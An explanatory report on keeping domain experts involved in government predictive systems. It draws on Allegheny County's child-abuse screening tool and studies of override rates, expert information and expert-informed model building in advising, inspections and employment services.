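# Keeping domain experts involved in government predictive systems: designs, evidence and limits

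## What human-in-the-loop means for predictive systems in government

A predictive system in government is software that uses past records to estimate how likely an outcome is in a given case. Officials use these estimates to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, which benefit claims to check and which job seekers to offer extra help. The estimate is usually a risk score, given as a number or a band such as "high" or "low". Most agencies promise that the score alone will not decide a case and that a "human in the loop" will remain. The phrase covers any arrangement in which a person helps train the system, decide individual cases, or both. In government, that person is usually a domain expert, someone trained in the work itself, such as a caseworker, an inspector or an employment counsellor.

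Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has run a well-documented system of this kind since August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information and a supervisor decides whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives both a score from 1 to 20 to weigh alongside what the caller said.

### From past records to a score

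The developers of a predictive system must first choose an outcome to predict. Allegheny County wanted to know which children would be seriously harmed, but no record measures that well. The county Department of Human Services report *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the alternatives. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are unambiguous but too rare to model. In almost five years of calls, only 21 children died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report. Official findings of abuse mean little for the less severe reports that the hotline has discretion over. The developers chose placement in foster care within two years, which requires a judge's order. They added a second outcome, a repeat call about a child whose first report the county had not investigated, but later dropped it.

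Removal from home is therefore a proxy, a recorded event used in place of harm, which nobody can observe directly. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score on its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model predicts removal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, tested the proxy by comparing scores with the records of Pittsburgh's children's hospital. After a high-risk report, a child's odds of needing treatment for an abusive injury were 1.46 times those of other children. They ran the same comparison for cancer, which should be unrelated to the score. They found no clear link across all children, but among non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same group. The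 score seems to track something about children's safety, but less cleanly than the county's description implies.

The next component is the training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. For the version that the county launched in late 2018, Vaithianathan and colleagues assembled 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report. They attached 451 variables to each record, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. They then trained and tested the model on only the 45,801 records in which the county had opened an investigation. LASSO, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to the prediction, kept 126 of the 451 and gave each a weight.

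That restriction is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an agency knows outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on. Half the children in the historical records had been investigated, and what happened to them afterwards was partly a result of the investigation. The developers of the first version acknowledged that patterns in such data reflect both a child's underlying risk and the decisions of earlier screeners.

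The finished score is a rank, not a percentage. The developers ordered the records by predicted chance of removal and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means the top 5%. If a report names several children, the screener sees the highest score among them. In records not used for training, a child whom a court later removed from home ranked above a child who stayed at home about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

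### From a score to a decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, which made up 17% of reports in 2015. For other reports, the screener questions the caller, searches the county's records on the family, and enters risk and safety ratings before running the tool. The screener and supervisor then discuss the report, occasionally after a colleague has visited the home. The supervisor decides whether to investigate, and investigators never see the tool's score.

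A threshold connects the score to an action. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the rules then in force in an April 2024 research summary. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the default decision to "investigate". If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, the report falls under a "low-risk protocol" and the default is not to investigate. All other reports show the number and have no default. A supervisor can override either default.

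These thresholds are policy choices, and the county has changed them. In 2019 the low-risk protocol applied only to scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12. Under those rules, 24% of reports fell under the high-risk protocol, 4% fell under the low-risk protocol, and the remaining 72% were left to full discretion. The wider low-risk band of 2024 must have brought more families under a default of no investigation, unless the mix of reports changed substantially.

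Overrides are common. The first version of the tool labelled its top group "mandatory" for investigation, yet supervisors sent investigators in only 61% of those cases, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). They also investigated 31% of the reports with low scores. The county says that many children in the top group were older and had long histories in its records, and that screeners did not see the allegations against their families as abuse or neglect. Supervisors had to justify such overrides in writing.

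The last step is to record what followed: the investigator's findings, a new call, a removal, or nothing. Developers can use those records to build the next version of the model.

Experts can contribute at any of these points, and in Allegheny they contributed at several. Frontline staff told the developers that the choice of which child to list as the "victim" was somewhat arbitrary, so the model scores every child in the report. Screeners thought that many reports with a high score for repeat calls did not warrant an investigation. Some of those families were in custody disputes that led to repeated calls, and the county dropped the repeat-call outcome in the second version. Screeners also asked for the current allegation to count towards the score. The developers had deliberately left it out so that the screener could judge the allegation while the model summarised the family's history.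 The county agreed to include it because doing so increased staff confidence in the score. The score and the screener now rely partly on the same information, so the score is less independent of the screener's judgment. Once the tool was running, staff could report scores that looked wrong, and managers reviewed the tool's performance every month.

### Learning loops and decision review

"Human in the loop" can mean either a learning loop or decision review. A learning loop uses experts' labels, corrections or findings to change the model. In decision review, an expert examines a single case, with the system's output at hand, before the decision takes effect. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this ambiguity does harm.

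Wilson and colleagues trace the metaphor to control engineering. In a remotely operated machine, sensors send information to a controller, the controller instructs a motor, and the sensors detect the effect. A person can be part of that loop. A deployed decision system takes in information from many places and issues a decision, but the result does not routinely return to the system. Wilson and colleagues accept that a real loop exists where people's feedback improves a model, but they class this as an extension of training and write that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". They use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to mean language that uses the presence of a person to make a system look safe without showing what the person does. They advise asking whether the human takes part in training or in decisions and, if in decisions, what evidence there is of any effect.

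The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no new data. Wilson and colleagues go too far in claiming that systems which learn from human feedback are far from deployment in high-stakes settings. That may be right for continuous, interactive learning, but Allegheny's screeners did slowly change a live system from one version to the next.

Decision review and the learning loop remain distinct, and an agency can do either one well and the other poorly. When the county dropped the repeat-call outcome in 2018, the change did nothing for families who had received a high score because of it in the previous two years. Only a supervisor looking at their case at the time could have helped them. Conversely, a supervisor's override may not affect the model. The developers trained the second version only on investigated reports, so a high-scoring report that a supervisor declines to investigate provides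 no outcome for that kind of training.

### Errors and base rates

Wherever an agency sets its threshold, the system will produce some false positives, where it flags a case but the outcome would not have occurred, and some false negatives, where it does not flag a case but the outcome does occur. In child protection, a false positive can put a family through a needless and stigmatising investigation, and a false negative can leave a child in danger. The expected number of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs.

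The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 reports, 100 would end in a removal, so the base rate is 10%.

| | Removal | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 140 (false positives) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system finds 60 of the 100 children, but 70% of its flags are wrong because the "no removal" column has nine times as many families that it could wrongly flag. If the base rate were 2% and the system were just as good at telling the two groups apart, it would flag 12 children correctly and about 152 wrongly, so only 7% of flags would be right. A lower threshold would catch more of the children at risk but would also produce more false positives.

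Allegheny's real figures are similar in size. When the developers applied the first version to historical records, 22% of the children in the top group entered foster care within two years, against about 10% of all children and 2% of those in the lowest group. Nearly four in five of the children the tool would have flagged stayed at home. Not all of these cases were false alarms, since an investigation may have led to help that made removal unnecessary, and some harm is never discovered.

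In decision review, the expert must clear families among the table's 140 without dismissing reports about children among the 60, and should ideally find some of the 40 children the system missed. Counting overrides does not measure whether this happens. A supervisor who decided each of the 200 flagged reports by coin toss would, on average, spare 70 families an investigation and miss 30 children. Allegheny's 61% shows that supervisors used their discretion, but not whether they used it well.

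### Why agencies promise a person, and the doubt about it

The most practical reason to keep a person in the loop is that people know things the records do not contain. Screeners in Allegheny County complained that the score did not reflect individual circumstances, such as a family whose situation was improving with the services it received. Agencies also want the public to accept these systems, and county officials have insisted from the start that they did not intend the tool to replace human decisions. When a supervisor signs off a case, a family or court has someone to hold responsible. Wilson and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, while some protections in EU data-protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. That limit gives organisations a reason to add a person even if the person does not influence the decision.

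The US federal government is now paying for more such systems. In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million for ten three-year projects in state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies. The uses it favoured included risk scoring at hotline intake. It argues that professional judgement is "prone to error when used on its own", particularly where staff turnover and caseloads are high, yet it relies on the same professionals as a safeguard. Applicants had to explain how staff would use the predictions together with "professional judgment and oversight", how the agency would recalibrate its model, and how its thresholds would allow for "clinical overrides".

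Indiana received one of the ten grants, according to the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). The state is building an algorithm to match foster children with families, and its officials say staff will review the matches and override unsuitable ones. Allegheny County now uses the approach outside child protection. *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), from the county's Department of Human Services, describes a tool, also built on the county's administrative records, that helps staff decide which homeless people to admit first to housing services.

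Wilson and colleagues take their central doubt from Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that policies of human oversight assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they cannot, promising human oversight lets an agency adopt a flawed system and avoid blame for the harm. Working conditions in Allegheny illustrate this concern. Hotline staff there make more than 80 screening decisions a day. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and calls were rising, they began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some of the reports they had set aside as not serious turned out to have high scores, and the county says it was lucky to notice.

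In that episode, staff judged cases without the score. The opposite failure is deference, in which an official follows the system's output without judging the case independently. Deference is harder to detect because a supervisor who studies a report and agrees with the default leaves the same entry in the case file as one who accepts the default without reading the report.

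## When an expert's review adds accuracy and when it removes it

An expert's review can change a decision's accuracy only if the expert overrides the recommendation, and the override helps only if the recommendation was wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not in itself lead to better outcomes. For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula gives the conditions under which it does.

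### Gains and losses from overriding

Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, h the chance that the expert overrides a wrong one, and f the chance that the expert overrides a right one. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces an error. It follows that:

net gain per case = e·h − (1 − e)·f

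Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong (e = 10%), and the expert corrects half of those (h = 50%), or 50 decisions. If the expert also overrides 5% of the 900 right recommendations (f = 5%), 45 correct decisions become errors, and the review adds 5 correct decisions overall. If f is 6%, 54 correct decisions become errors, and the review results in 4 fewer correct decisions overall. The review breaks even when f = e·h/(1 − e), which is about 5.6% here.

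For review to add accuracy, h must be more than (1 − e)/e times as large as f, which here means nine times. This requirement gets stricter as the system improves. If 30% of recommendations were wrong, the same expert could override up to 21% of the right ones and still break even. If 2% were wrong, the limit would be about 1%. So if an agency improves its model without changing its review procedure, a reviewer who used to add accuracy can start to reduce it.

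Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues derive equivalent results in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) for systems that are right more than half the time. A reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate (h equals f) and on average never does better than the system alone. Each further override lowers expected accuracy. If a training course or a new screen design persuades such a reviewer to override less, accuracy will rise even though the reviewer's judgment has not improved.

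The condition "more than half the time" matters in child protection. In the previous section's invented table, 140 of the 200 flags were wrong, so e was 70% among flagged reports. A supervisor who decided those reports by coin toss would, on average, make 40 more correct decisions than one who followed every flag. Flagging nobody would do even better, cutting total errors from 180 to 100. No child protection agency would accept that, because this total gives a missed child and a needless investigation equal weight.

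The remedy is to weight each error by the harm it causes. If a is the harm of leaving a wrong recommendation in place and b the harm of overturning a right one, the net gain per case becomes e·h·a − (1 − e)·f·b. For flagged reports, a is the harm of a needless investigation and b the harm of missing a child in danger. For unflagged reports, the two are swapped. If missing a child is five times as harmful as a needless investigation, deciding by coin toss spares 70 families but misses 30 children, a net loss of 80 needless investigations. A supervisor who clears the same 70 families and misses only 6 children achieves a net gain of 40. Among the 800 unflagged reports, a supervisor who finds 10 of the 40 missed children but orders 38 needless investigations makes the decisions less accurate overall, but also less harmful.

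### Limits set by the override rate

An agency can count its overrides long before it knows which were right, and that count limits how many errors its experts can have caught. The override rate r equals e·h + (1 − e)·f, where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong recommendations that experts override, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they override. Since e·h cannot exceed r, h cannot exceed r/e. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and experts override 1% of cases, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors, so at least 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the example took effect, however skilled the reviewers were.

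Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations must make the decisions less accurate. In 1,000 cases the system makes only 100 errors, so if a reviewer overrides more than 200 recommendations, more than half of those overrides must be wrong. In general, review cannot add accuracy if the share of recommendations overridden is more than twice the system's error rate.

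Between these limits, the override rate is a poor guide to accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who overrides three of ten recommendations, seven of which are right. The final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, and would average 58% if the reviewer picked the three at random. Allegheny's supervisors overrode 39% of "mandatory" labels, and that figure is just as hard to interpret. If 22 of every 100 such cases would have ended in a removal, the supervisors may have missed anywhere from none to all of those children.

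Researchers can learn more by having people decide first, then showing them the system's advice and recording whether they change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this approach, and notes that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first decision and the advice agree. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such first stage. People may also stick to an answer they have already given. A field estimate of h and f therefore reflects the whole arrangement, including when the expert sees the score.

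### Detecting the system's errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse review with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal (here, a system error) from background noise. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily the reviewer reports an error given the same evidence).

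*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard version, in which the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves. One curve is for cases where the recommendation is right. The other is for cases where it is wrong, and is shifted towards stronger evidence of error. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The expert overrides the recommendation when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both h and f. To raise h without raising f, the expert needs greater sensitivity.

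The expert in the first example, with h = 50% and f = 5%, has a d′ of about 1.6. The table shows the results the same expert would get in 1,000 cases with different thresholds, rounded to whole cases except in the last row.

| Wrong recommendations | Threshold | Errors caught | Right recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | As in the first example | 50 | 45 |
| 100 | Best for accuracy | 30 | 14 |
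| 100 | Best if a missed error is nine times as harmful as a spoiled decision | 79 | 185 |
| 10 | Best for accuracy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To maximise accuracy, an expert should override a recommendation only when the evidence would be at least (1 − e)/e times as likely if the recommendation were wrong as if it were right, where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong. When 10% are wrong, that ratio is 9. An expert using this stricter threshold catches fewer errors than in the first example but gains 16 correct decisions instead of 5. When only 1% are wrong, the ratio is 99, and the best possible reviewer with the same sensitivity catches about one error in forty.

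So even a diligent, careful reviewer can miss nearly all of a good system's errors. Telling staff to be more vigilant lowers their threshold for overriding the system, which is worth doing if missed errors do enough harm. In the third row, the expert overrides 264 cases, more than the limit of 200, so accuracy necessarily falls, but total harm falls too.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of a system's output. For monitoring to succeed, according to the paper, the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority and a practical means to intervene. A caseworker who sees only the score and a summary of the records behind it may lack the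 relevant information, and greater effort will not make up for that.

The system's recommendation also affects the reviewer's threshold, and to some extent it should. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best reviewer uses two thresholds, accepting weaker evidence of a problem when the system has raised an alert and demanding stronger evidence when it has not. A supervisor who investigates more readily after a high score is therefore not necessarily showing automation bias, but the shift may be too large. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that recommendations can change people's thresholds, and so the kinds of error they make, while overall performance looks the same. When the assistance presented evidence for people to test their own hypotheses, their thresholds stayed close to those of people working without AI. The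 kind of error matters at a child-abuse hotline, where the same number of errors would be a worse result if more of them were missed children.

### Information the model lacks

Sensitivity depends largely on what the expert knows that lies outside the model's scope. Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, call such facts "unknown knowns". An expert who reads the same records as the model and weighs them in a similar way will tend to make the same mistakes, and so will tend to agree with the model when it is wrong. Allegheny took this risk when it added the current allegation to the score.

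Experts can have valuable information and still predict less accurately than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two factors, one recorded and one visible only to the expert. The model uses the recorded factor precisely. The expert sees both factors but registers only whether each is high or low, and judges somewhat inconsistently. The model can therefore be more accurate, even though the expert's opinion contains information that no model trained on the records could reproduce.

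To test whether experts add anything beyond the recorded data, Alur and colleagues pair cases with identical records and randomly swap the experts' decisions within each pair. If the experts add nothing, the swaps should make the decisions no less accurate on average. If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled versions, the experts must be using information outside the records.

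The test covered 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors admitted 86% of them, though only about 42% of all the patients turned out to need it, so 55% of the doctors' decisions were correct. A standard risk score based on nine patient characteristics was correct in 79% of cases at its most accurate threshold, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed admission, compared with about 1% for the doctors. At a more cautious threshold, the score would have missed nearly as few of these patients as the doctors did and was correct in 60% of cases. But the doctors were using information that the score lacks. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. One plausible source of this information is the use of blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about but the score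 doesn't include.

An agency could run a similar test on pairs of cases with the same score, since few families would match on all 126 variables in Allegheny's second model. The result would be weaker than with exact matches, because the expert's advantage might come from recorded facts that the model used badly. The test also requires outcomes for both cases in a pair, which the selective labels problem can make hard to obtain. A positive result would establish only that useful information exists, and the agency would still have to find a way to use it.

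Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a method for deciding how much weight to give an expert's judgment. They divide cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. Within each group, they use past cases to learn how far the expert's opinion should move the prediction. They prove that this method's squared error is lower than any such model's by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome, apart from a small approximation error. Where that covariance is zero, the method gives the expert no weight. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) extends the idea to deferral rules, under which the system passes selected cases to a person.

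An X-ray experiment shows how much it matters how experts' and algorithms' judgments are combined. Across 500 X-rays, three radiologists and eight algorithms did about equally well at detecting a collapsed lung. In 148 cases, nearly 30% of the sample, every algorithm diagnosed a collapse, but the radiologists recognised some of the patients who did not have one. Within this group, the radiologists scored higher than the algorithms on a correlation measure. The algorithms scored zero because they gave every patient the same answer.

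The radiologists' opinions were informative, but measured by simple accuracy, replacing the algorithms' answers with them would have produced a net gain of at most one correct diagnosis. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. If the radiologists had been free to override the algorithms, the first would have corrected 18 diagnoses and introduced 17 errors, the second would have corrected 20 and introduced 29, and the third would have corrected 8 and introduced 7. The standard for a correct diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, which may have favoured the radiologists being tested.

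### Conditions for complementarity

Complementarity means that the expert and the system together do better than either would alone. A positive net gain in the override formula is a weaker result, because it compares the reviewed decisions only with the system's. If expert review raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, but the experts alone would be right in 95% of cases, the net gain is positive even though the reviewed decisions are less accurate than the experts' own would be.

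Suppose instead that the expert alone is right in 80% of cases, regardless of whether the system is right. An expert who always follows their own view will correct 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations but spoil 180 of the 900 right ones, lowering accuracy from 90% to 80%. This expert can improve on the system's accuracy only by deferring to it in some disagreements but not others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who adopt an AI's answer whenever their own chance of being right falls below a cutoff. As the workers rely on the AI more, accuracy rises and then falls, peaking when the cutoff equals the AI's chance of being right. The workers can find that peak only if they know their own chance of being right on each case.

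Experts who know how reliable their own judgement is may still not improve a system's accuracy. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for experts and systems that are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will, in some settings, be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whichever party is more confident.

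An expert's confidence may be justified overall but not in the cases where the system disagrees. Suppose a caseworker is 90% sure that each of 100 children is safe, and is right about 90 of them. The system estimates a 60% chance of danger for 10 of the children. Those may be the same 10 the caseworker is wrong about. A rule that follows the more confident party would then side with the caseworker, and be wrong, in all 10 cases.

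The theorem concerns the worst case, so a given rule may still work well in a particular agency, but the agency needs evidence about how the expert's errors relate to the model's. Peng and colleagues attribute successful combinations either to independence between the expert's judgments and the model's predictions or to someone having learned from past outcomes which to trust in which cases. Independence is hard to guarantee when the expert has already seen the score. Learning requires a record of disagreements and their outcomes, which an agency will lack if it stores only final decisions.

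The one safe exception is that a calibrated party can always overrule the other when it is completely certain. For example, a caseworker who finds that the system scored the wrong family's records can safely override it. But experts who intervene only in such cases will rarely override, and the ceiling of r/e means they will catch few of the system's errors.

### Fairness and the benefit of acting

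All these calculations depend on agreement about which recommendations were wrong. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection to unfair outputs, and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can classify an override as a caught error or a false alarm. Two supervisors who apply different standards may both detect unfairness perfectly and still override different cases. Some unfairness is also visible only across many decisions. A supervisor looking at one family cannot see that the system flags similar families at different rates, so Gaube and colleagues assign monitoring for such patterns to people who work with aggregate data.

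The outcome label can also make a good override look like a mistake. If a supervisor investigates a low-scoring report and the family gets help that keeps the child safe at home, the record shows no removal. An evaluation based on that label would count the override as a mistake and add it to f, although the supervisor achieved what the agency wanted. Both studies by Alur and colleagues set aside situations like this, in which the decision changes the outcome.

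Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) study that problem in *Discretion in the Loop*, using data from Georgia State University, a public university where advisers used an algorithm's warnings to support students. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the outcome, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it helps more because of that information. For example, one adviser learned that a student could not walk long distances and planned a timetable with classrooms close together. A more accurate forecast of the student's grades would not have produced that timetable.

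They then prove that records of students' characteristics, advisers' actions and later outcomes cannot by themselves establish that an action was expertly targeted, because two different causal explanations can produce identical records. Advisers may also give the most help to students whose troubles the algorithm cannot detect, which would make useful help look harmful because it is associated with poor results.

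The records allow a weaker test of whether actions and later outcomes remain related among students who look alike to the algorithm. Five kinds of intervention passed at the 5% significance level, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly expertly targeted. That is a generous upper estimate, because an intervention can pass if it only affects outcomes or only reflects private information. The advisers' notes strengthen the case for expert targeting, since they often mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans that the algorithm did not have.

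A randomised trial found that the advising programme raised Georgia State's six-year graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial compared ordinary advising with the full programme, which included specially trained advisers and regular reviews of students' plans, so it cannot isolate the value of the advisers' discretion. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven participating institutions where the programme had a significant positive effect.

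## Involving experts in building and retraining the model

Georgia State's advisers applied their knowledge to one student at a time. Experts also know things that affect thousands of cases, such as what their colleagues take the time to record and which rules changed last year. If developers build that knowledge into the model, it can improve every later score, including those no reviewer has time to question, but any mistake they build in can affect just as many scores.

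### What experts can find at each stage

*Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways in which a predictive model can fit badly with the public decision it informs. One concerns how officials use the output, and the other four concern the data and the goals. Distribution shift occurs when the cases an agency scores now differ from those the model was trained on. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one the agency cares about. Past decisions distort the data when earlier help or enforcement changed what happened to people. Competing objectives are a problem when an agency has several aims but the model predicts only one outcome.

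| Stage | What experts can do | Fault they may find |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the outcome | Weigh the agency's aims against each other | Competing objectives |
| Checking the label | Explain what staff record, and when | Label bias |
| Selecting inputs | Tell signs of risk from traces of how staff work | Past decisions |
| Examining confident errors | Suggest what the data lack or misstate | Label bias, past decisions |
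| Labelling new cases | Find outcomes that the records lack | Past decisions |
| Watching for drift | Report new rules and new behaviour | Distribution shift |
| Calling for withdrawal | Argue that repair is no longer enough | Any of the four |

US tax audits show how much it matters which outcome a model predicts. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research showing that the Internal Revenue Service disproportionately audits people on low incomes, although high earners misreport more. Predicting the amount of misreported income, instead of the chance of any misreporting, spreads audits much more evenly without an explicit fairness rule. They argue that developers should not make that choice alone. What to predict also depends on the reason for a policy. If an employment agency gives priority to high-risk job seekers because they deserve more help, a risk score is enough. If it does so because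 early help works best for them, it needs an estimate of what the help achieves, which a risk score does not provide.

Checking the label requires knowing how events get recorded. Some US health algorithms used expected spending as a stand-in for medical need. They underestimated the needs of Black patients because less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. More records of the same kind would not have fixed this. Staff who know which patients get referred are more likely to notice the problem than a developer who sees only the spending data.

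The effects of past decisions on the data are harder to spot because the label may be accurate. If job seekers who received intensive support found work sooner because of it, a model that doesn't account for the support will rate similar people as low-risk. If the agency then withdraws the support, those predictions will be wrong. Counsellors can tell developers who used to get priority and why, which matters because agencies' records of past help are often incomplete.

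Once a model is in use, frontline staff may notice change before it shows up in the statistics. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 criminal investigators at a UK agency about a planned system. The investigators wanted people to validate the system's output and check data it might misread. They also expected to help the system adapt as offenders' behaviour and government guidance changed. One wanted it to adapt when new information became common, though "not week by week". Some said they would gladly give the system feedback to learn from, but interviews about a planned system cannot show whether busy investigators would keep doing so.

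Agencies also need a procedure for acting on such warnings. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and mention periodic re-approval, under which a system needs new permission to stay in use. Re-approval would give experts a scheduled opportunity to argue for withdrawing the system.

### Repeated sessions with Dutch transport inspectors

Hoogland (2022), in *Characterization and Mitigation of High-Confidence Errors*, worked through several of these stages at the Dutch Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate, whose inspectors stop lorries to check for overloading, missing licences and excessive driving hours. To estimate which vehicles were breaking the law, the agency's data scientists were developing a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They had records of 8,584 inspections, a third of which had found a violation. The model's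 confidence was the share of trees that voted for "violation", and Hoogland focused on predictions that were confident but wrong.

The month of the inspection influenced the first model most, followed by the inspection's longitude and latitude. Inspectors plan their work around the places and seasons in which they expect violations, so the model had largely learned their habits. This didn't help inspectors at the roadside, who already knew the month and the place, so the data scientists removed these inputs.

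Hoogland found that problem by analysing the data. The inspectors' main contribution was to suggest what the model should use instead, in three types of session:

- In exploratory sessions, the data scientists spent a day with four inspectors of dangerous goods, then asked seven road inspectors to list and rank the signs of a violation.
- In an in-depth session, four inspectors discussed which of the available data were relevant.
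- In an analysis session, three inspectors judged eight vehicles and compared their views with the model's.

The dangerous-goods inspectors worked separately and did not need a risk score, so the team dropped their violations from the outcome. The road inspectors relied heavily on visible signs such as rust or sagging tyres, which were not in the data. The team left those signs to the inspectors and added data from automatic weighing points, including how often a vehicle was overloaded and on which days it travelled. After the analysis session, the team added speeding and changed how it coded missing data. In one of the model's most confident misses, the software had filled in zeros for a vehicle with no data, and the model had rated the vehicle very unlikely to be in violation.

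| | First model | After the first two types of session | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found a violation | 33.0% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Flagged vehicles actually in violation | 56.8% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Second row divided by first | 1.72 | 2.16 | 2.22 |
| Average confidence, top 20% of errors | 0.704 | 0.759 | 0.705 |
| Average confidence, top 5% of errors | 0.780 | 0.841 | 0.829 |
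| All vehicles misclassified | 32.3% | 23.5% | 23.4% |

Hoogland reports that precision, the share of flags that are right, rose by about 29% after allowing for the lower base rate. Some of that gain may reflect the change of task, since the final model no longer had to predict dangerous-goods violations. It is also unclear from the figures how much of the gain came from the sessions and how much from Hoogland's own data analysis. The project set out to reduce the model's most confident errors, but these became more confident. Calling every lorry compliant would have misclassified 23.5% of vehicles, almost the same share as the final model did. However, precision matters more than overall accuracy for an agency deciding which lorries to stop.

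The analysis session was more troubling, because the model was wrong about five of the eight vehicles and the inspectors agreed with it every time. They had given their judgments before seeing the model's. Hoogland considers this agreement good for trust. Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Role of Domain Experts in Characterizing and Mitigating Machine Learning Errors*, add that a vehicle may be risky even if it was compliant on the day. That could justify the three false alarms, but the other two errors were violations that the model had rated as less than 10% likely.

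The result means that these inspectors would have corrected none of the five errors if they had been reviewing the model's decisions. They may do better at the roadside. In the session they saw a photograph and facts that the data scientists had chosen, mostly from the ones that influenced the model's scores. A session meant to uncover errors should also give experts information that the model did not use.

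### Adding counsellors' knowledge to OTT

The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund has used OTT since 2020 to help counsellors decide who needs intensive support. OTT, a random forest model, estimates a person's chance of finding a job within 180 days. In *Augmenting public sector data-driven decision support systems with expert knowledge*, Leets (2022) used a knowledge-engineering technique to build the knowledge of caseworkers and the project's data scientists into the model, instead of using their advice only to choose data. Leets found some evidence that the revised model predicted better on new data and followed the rules of the field more closely.

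Only the first of these findings concerns accuracy. A model can follow counsellors' rules closely and reproduce any errors in them. Leets suggests using the technique where labelled data are scarce or circumstances change often, because a model trained only on old records is likely to do badly there. In those conditions, an experienced counsellor's imperfect rule may be better than a pattern learned from a few outdated cases.

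Experts can contribute more easily to a model they understand. *Data science as knowledge creation* describes a project at a Dutch inspectorate in which complex models predicted better, but staff sometimes preferred simpler ones because these let inspectors and analysts learn more from each other. An agency that makes this choice gives up some accuracy now in the hope that the inspectors' contributions will more than make up for it.

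### Patterns for collecting experts' labels

Andersen and Maalej (2023), in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, describe ten reusable design patterns for developers. Four apply to training, four to a system in use, and two to communication between people and the model. Andersen and Maalej drew the patterns from a literature search and their own experience, and leave testing their practical usefulness to later work.

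One pattern, Active Learning, aims to get the most from a limited number of labels:

1. The software ranks unlabelled cases by how much each would teach the model, often putting those it is least certain about first.
2. An expert labels the cases at the top of the list.
3. The developers add these labels to the training data and retrain the model.
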